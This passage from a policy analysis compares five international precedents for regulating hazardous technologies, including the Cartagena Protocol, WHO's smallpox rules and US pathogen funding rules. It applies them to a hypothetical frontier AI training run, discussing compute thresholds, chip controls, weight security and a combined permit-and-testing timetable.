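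Governments would therefore have to write the ban themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

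The table shows when state A's company would pass these limits and the existing legal thresholds, if it trained at a steady pace.

| Operations | Reached after | What applies at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3.5 minutes | Approval and monitoring, in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁴ | 5.8 hours | Prohibition, in the same draft |
| 10²⁵ | 2.4 days | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
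| 10²⁶ | 24 days | California's rules for the largest models |

The run is 500 times larger than the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. By 2025, two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had been trained with four to five times as much computing as the limit. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

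A permitted list could also name purposes, as the London rules do when they allow fertilization for scientific research. Governments could allow models that forecast the weather or predict protein shapes. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose to list, and state A's company could not claim the research exemption if it hoped to profit directly from the run.

The London amendment's rule against projects with unpredictable effects would be even stricter. Applied literally, it would stop every frontier run unless state A approved a smaller run and tested the result before deciding on a larger one.

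A permitted list puts the burden of proof on the developer, which Druzin and colleagues consider logical because the developer has most of the information. They would keep AI products off the market until people fully understood the possible harm. For this run, that would delay the launch but not the training, so thieves could still steal the weights while the company looked for proof. In its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Governments that wanted to reverse it would have to write that into a treaty.

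Governments should put the numerical threshold in an annex to the treaty because, as algorithms improve, they could change it much faster there than in the treaty's articles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a similar lesson from climate agreements, where scientific assessments help governments update their policies.

### Replacing grants with other levers

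The US government enforces its pathogen policy by withholding grants, but state A's company pays for its own run. Public money alone would not bring the run under the policy either, because the policy exempts most purely computational work.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) finds that many earlier American rules also don't cover privately funded work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a rule on screening DNA orders and calls on Congress to close it.

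In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed applying the older American rules on dangerous biology to AI. They gave an AI counterpart for each of the seven kinds of experiment those rules treat as worrying. For making a pathogen more harmful, the counterpart was using a model for disinformation or stronger cyberattacks. For changing which hosts a pathogen can infect, it was making models cheaper, so that more people can misuse them. They concluded that research on language models could count as research of concern.

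The analogy between hosts and prices is strained, because almost any tool that gets cheaper becomes available to more people who might misuse it. A trigger that covers language models in general would also not distinguish this run from a student's experiment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the benefits of a model with no specific purpose are hard to assess, and that funding rules do not apply to most large developers. They value the classification partly for its political symbolism, which would not restrain a company by itself.

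Governments have at least three other levers:

- **Chips:** If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the company needs about 120,000 chips for the whole 120 days. A government that controls chip sales or licenses large data centres could refuse before training starts.
- **Export licences:** State A could require a licence to send the weights to state B, as the Dutch government did for Fouchier's bird flu paper. By then the model already exists.
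- **Procurement:** State A could refuse to buy from companies that train without a review. If government contracts bring in 2% of the company's revenue, it may decide to do without them.

Only control over chips can physically prevent the training run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends regulating access to computing because people can easily copy algorithms and data. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments can restrict who gets the chips or regulate the hardware so that a large cluster needs authorization to exceed a set amount of computing.

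Chip controls can also affect work abroad, as NIH's grants did in Rotterdam. A few suppliers make most advanced chips, so the governments that regulate those suppliers have influence over data centres in other countries. That influence shrinks as other countries learn to make their own advanced chips.

Somebody must still judge the run, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that a rule needs a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. It criticizes putting NIH in charge of research it funds. State A would have a similar conflict of interest if it wanted its company to lead the world. A separate agency with its own budget would help, though the same government would appoint its leaders.

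### Approval by an international body

Under an AI version of the smallpox rules, the company would need permission from an international body before training. The body could also refuse to let it send the weights to state B, because the rules limit who may hold the dangerous material. This would be the strictest of the five routes, and WHO has applied such rules to only two laboratories.

Such a body would face between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, according to a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). If the rule covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 a year. There would be fewer developers than models, because one company can train several.

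WHO's committee assessed ten smallpox projects in 2018, so 14 to 16 runs a year would be manageable. Deciding what to do with older models would be harder. If someone trained a model with 6 × 10²⁷ operations, the model from state A would fall below a tenth of the record and leave the class. It would still be just as capable, in the same way that variola would be just as dangerous if biologists found a worse virus.

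The body would also need to know who had the weights. Inspectors can find a building with 120,000 chips, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could therefore check where companies train models much more easily than they could rule out a hidden copy. WHO has this problem too, as the forgotten vials in Maryland showed, but someone could copy the weights in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a vial.

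State A would be giving an outside body control over a product that its company hopes to sell in 100 countries, whereas nobody was selling smallpox virus when its two holders accepted WHO's review.

### The five cases side by side

The table compares how the five sets of rules came about. It counts the years from the first warning listed.

| | Cartagena Protocol | Lugano Convention | London Protocol's 2013 amendment | US pathogen funding rules | WHO smallpox rules |
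|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1973, from biologists | 1973, for modified organisms | 2007, from scientific advisers | 2011, about bird flu studies | Danger known long before 1979 |
| Triggering event | 1992 promise to consider a protocol | European draft on environmental damage, ready by 1989 | A company's plan to spread iron | Two teams made H5N1 spread between ferrets | Eradication, certified in 1979 |
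| Evidence at the time | No proven harm | Known harm from chemicals, none from modified organisms | About a dozen small experiments | Animal results and disputed accident risks | About 300 million deaths in the 20th century |
| Actors | Many seed companies and exporters | Any business doing dangerous work | One company and a few research teams | Two teams at first, many laboratories later | Two laboratories |
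| Trigger | Technique, then first shipment for release | Listed substances or significant risk | Listed activity and its purpose | Named agents at first, possible outcomes now | One named virus |
| Duty | Importing country's consent | Payment without proof of fault | Permit for research, ban on the rest | Review at first, now also a funding ban | WHO approval of each project |
| Years to a binding text | 27 | 20 | 6 | About 1, for grantees only | No binding text |
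| Years to entry into force | 30 | Never in force | Not in force after 19 | About 1, for grantees only | Recommendations applied from 1980 |

The rules that took effect quickly did not need ratification. US officials could attach conditions to grants, and the World Health Assembly could adopt recommendations that the two laboratories were willing to follow. The treaties were slower, and only the Cartagena Protocol is in force for the activity in its column. Thirty years is enough time for about 90 consecutive training runs like this one.

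The strength of the evidence seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people, yet states adopted only recommendations on it, while they adopted a binding treaty on modified organisms, which had no record of harm. Who would bear the burden probably mattered more. The Cartagena Protocol gave importing countries a right at exporters' expense, and most exporters stayed out. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of this burden from the effects of the evidence and the number of actors.

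### Where the comparison is weak

Governments classed all five of these technologies in some way. A fairer sample would also include technologies that worried scientists but that governments did not class, such as solar geoengineering and the mutant crops that breeders made with radiation and chemicals, and would count how many turned out to be dangerous. Without such a sample, the five cases cannot show how likely governments are to class AI as hazardous or whether early classification usually helps. They can still show how a particular trigger would apply to a particular training run, and they include rules that failed, such as the Lugano Convention.

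The choice of precedents can mislead in another way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the 1975 Asilomar meeting as proof that scientists can do risky research under careful controls without sacrificing progress, and cites decades of work without a documented public health incident. That record shows that the controls allowed progress, but it doesn't show that they prevented accidents.

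*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that the Asilomar approach would work for AI. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions, they were confident that colleagues would respect a pause, and one meeting could bring together most of the leading researchers. AI developers are more scattered and compete with each other. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and wrote a set of principles, which Chesterman describes as one of dozens of such documents and hardly authoritative.

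This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but it matters less for binding rules, which have covered private companies before. Seed companies had commercial reasons to resist the Cartagena Protocol, but they still have to obey the import laws of countries that apply it.

#### One model, many uses

Reviewers can weigh the danger of a bird flu experiment against its possible benefit to vaccine research. This is harder for an AI training run, because the resulting model might help doctors, programmers and criminals, and banning the run would prevent all three uses.

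But recombinant DNA was also a general technique, with uses from medicine to farming. NIH set containment conditions for making modified organisms and left decisions about particular products to other agencies, rather than trying to weigh every use at once. State A could similarly require the company to secure its data centre and test the model, and regulate medical or financial uses separately. This approach is easier to defend if the danger comes mainly from the model escaping or from a few kinds of misuse than if harm builds up across thousands of ordinary uses.

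#### Copying

Organisms also copy themselves, but an AI model can be copied faster and at lower cost. A modified maize plant needs a season to produce seed, and a gene drive needs several generations to spread, while anyone with a model's weights can send them around the world in hours.

Repeating the training is much harder than copying its result, which is a reason to act before the run. Druzin and colleagues are pessimistic even about controls at this stage, because AI is code and the barriers to building it are falling fast. Grinbaum and Adomaitis likewise point to Stanford Alpaca, a capable model that researchers made cheaply in 2023. But the Alpaca team started from a model that a large company had already trained. Such examples show that controls weaken once weights are public, but they are less relevant to whether a small group could carry out a frontier run. Better algorithms will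 gradually make that easier, so a limit on computing gives governments time that they have to use for other measures.

#### Strategic value

States may refuse to limit a technology that they expect to decide who is richest or strongest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The United States would then have given up its lead without making the technology much safer, so Scher and colleagues want a global agreement.

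Chesterman's nuclear history offers some encouragement. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed putting all atomic power under an international organization, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered a different bargain: countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up seeking a bomb. Four years later, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to help carry it out. Chesterman proposes a similar agency for AI.

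There are two reasons for caution in comparing AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the criticism that governments don't agree on AI's dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for AI, because inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

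#### Physical consequences

The International Law Commission's articles cover only harm that comes through an activity's physical consequences. If someone uses the model to shut down a power station in another country, people may die, but the training run would have led to their deaths only through computer signals and another person's decision. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that harm came through the training run's physical consequences. Lost jobs or manipulated elections would be much harder to bring under the articles.

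Druzin and colleagues avoid the problem by relying on precaution. They cite the WTO's agreement on food safety and decisions by EU courts as evidence that precaution now applies beyond the environment. They also acknowledge authorities who disagree, including the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law was still restricted to the environment. This dispute affects states' existing obligations, but it would not stop them from writing a treaty that covered harm through software, because they can define damage however they like.

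### Combining the rules

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas criticize proposals for AI institutions that rely on "light and unreflexive analogies" to other fields and neglect treaty design. They favour a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and later add detailed protocols. Many such conventions have been ineffective, so they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already agree. Reporting serious incidents might be a place to start, since both the EU and California require it.

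The 1992 biodiversity convention and the Cartagena Protocol followed this two-step pattern, and the second step took eight years. The approach helps governments start before they agree on everything, but it can be slow.

National laws can achieve part of this sooner. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggest that a British law could cover foreign companies whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would normally rely on credible assurances from the regulator in the company's home country, but could act directly in an emergency. If other countries did the same, state A's regulator could assess the model once, instead of 100 governments each assessing it. But those governments would have to trust that regulator, and the word "foreseeable"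 could exclude abilities that nobody predicted before training.

Other proposals would limit computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues would combine a ban on the largest training runs with prior approval, chip tracking, export controls and limits on some research. Their coalition would require any set of more than 16 H100-type chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. They admit that the political will for the plan does not exist and suggest introducing it in stages.

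A less drastic combination could use parts of all five precedents without banning the run. The table gives one possible timetable.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | The company submits a risk assessment, and independent reviewers have 90 days to examine it | US pathogen policy |
| 0 | State A issues a permit and authorizes the data centre to exceed a threshold listed in an annex | London Protocol, with chip controls in place of a ban on dumping |
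| 24 | At 10²⁶ operations the company tests the unfinished model. If it finds a listed danger, it stops and reports this within 24 hours | US pathogen policy |
| 120 | Training ends, and international inspectors check the security of the weights | WHO smallpox rules |
| 150 | The company shows that it has insurance and opens the model to users | Lugano Convention |
| By 165 | State A posts its approval for other governments to see | Cartagena Protocol's grain procedure |
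| By 420 | State B decides whether to accept the weights, if the company applies on day 150 | Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure |

The company would lose about four months, 90 days before training and 30 before launch. State A could shorten the first wait by reviewing the company's security and testing methods once a year, so that each run needed only a short update. The test on day 24 would be less reliable than a test of the finished model, since some abilities appear only in the later stages of training, but it would still let the company stop before using most of the computing.

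Each safeguard can partly make up for the failure of another. If the reviewers underestimate the model, the test during training may reveal the mistake, and if both fail, the insurance may compensate some victims. But the safeguards are not fully independent, because state A appoints the reviewers, issues the permit and approves the launch. If it wants its company to win a race, the review, permit and approval could all fail together. State B could still refuse the weights, and other governments could try to block access, though users can often get around such blocks. To stop the training itself, these governments would need the help of the few countries that control the supply of chips.
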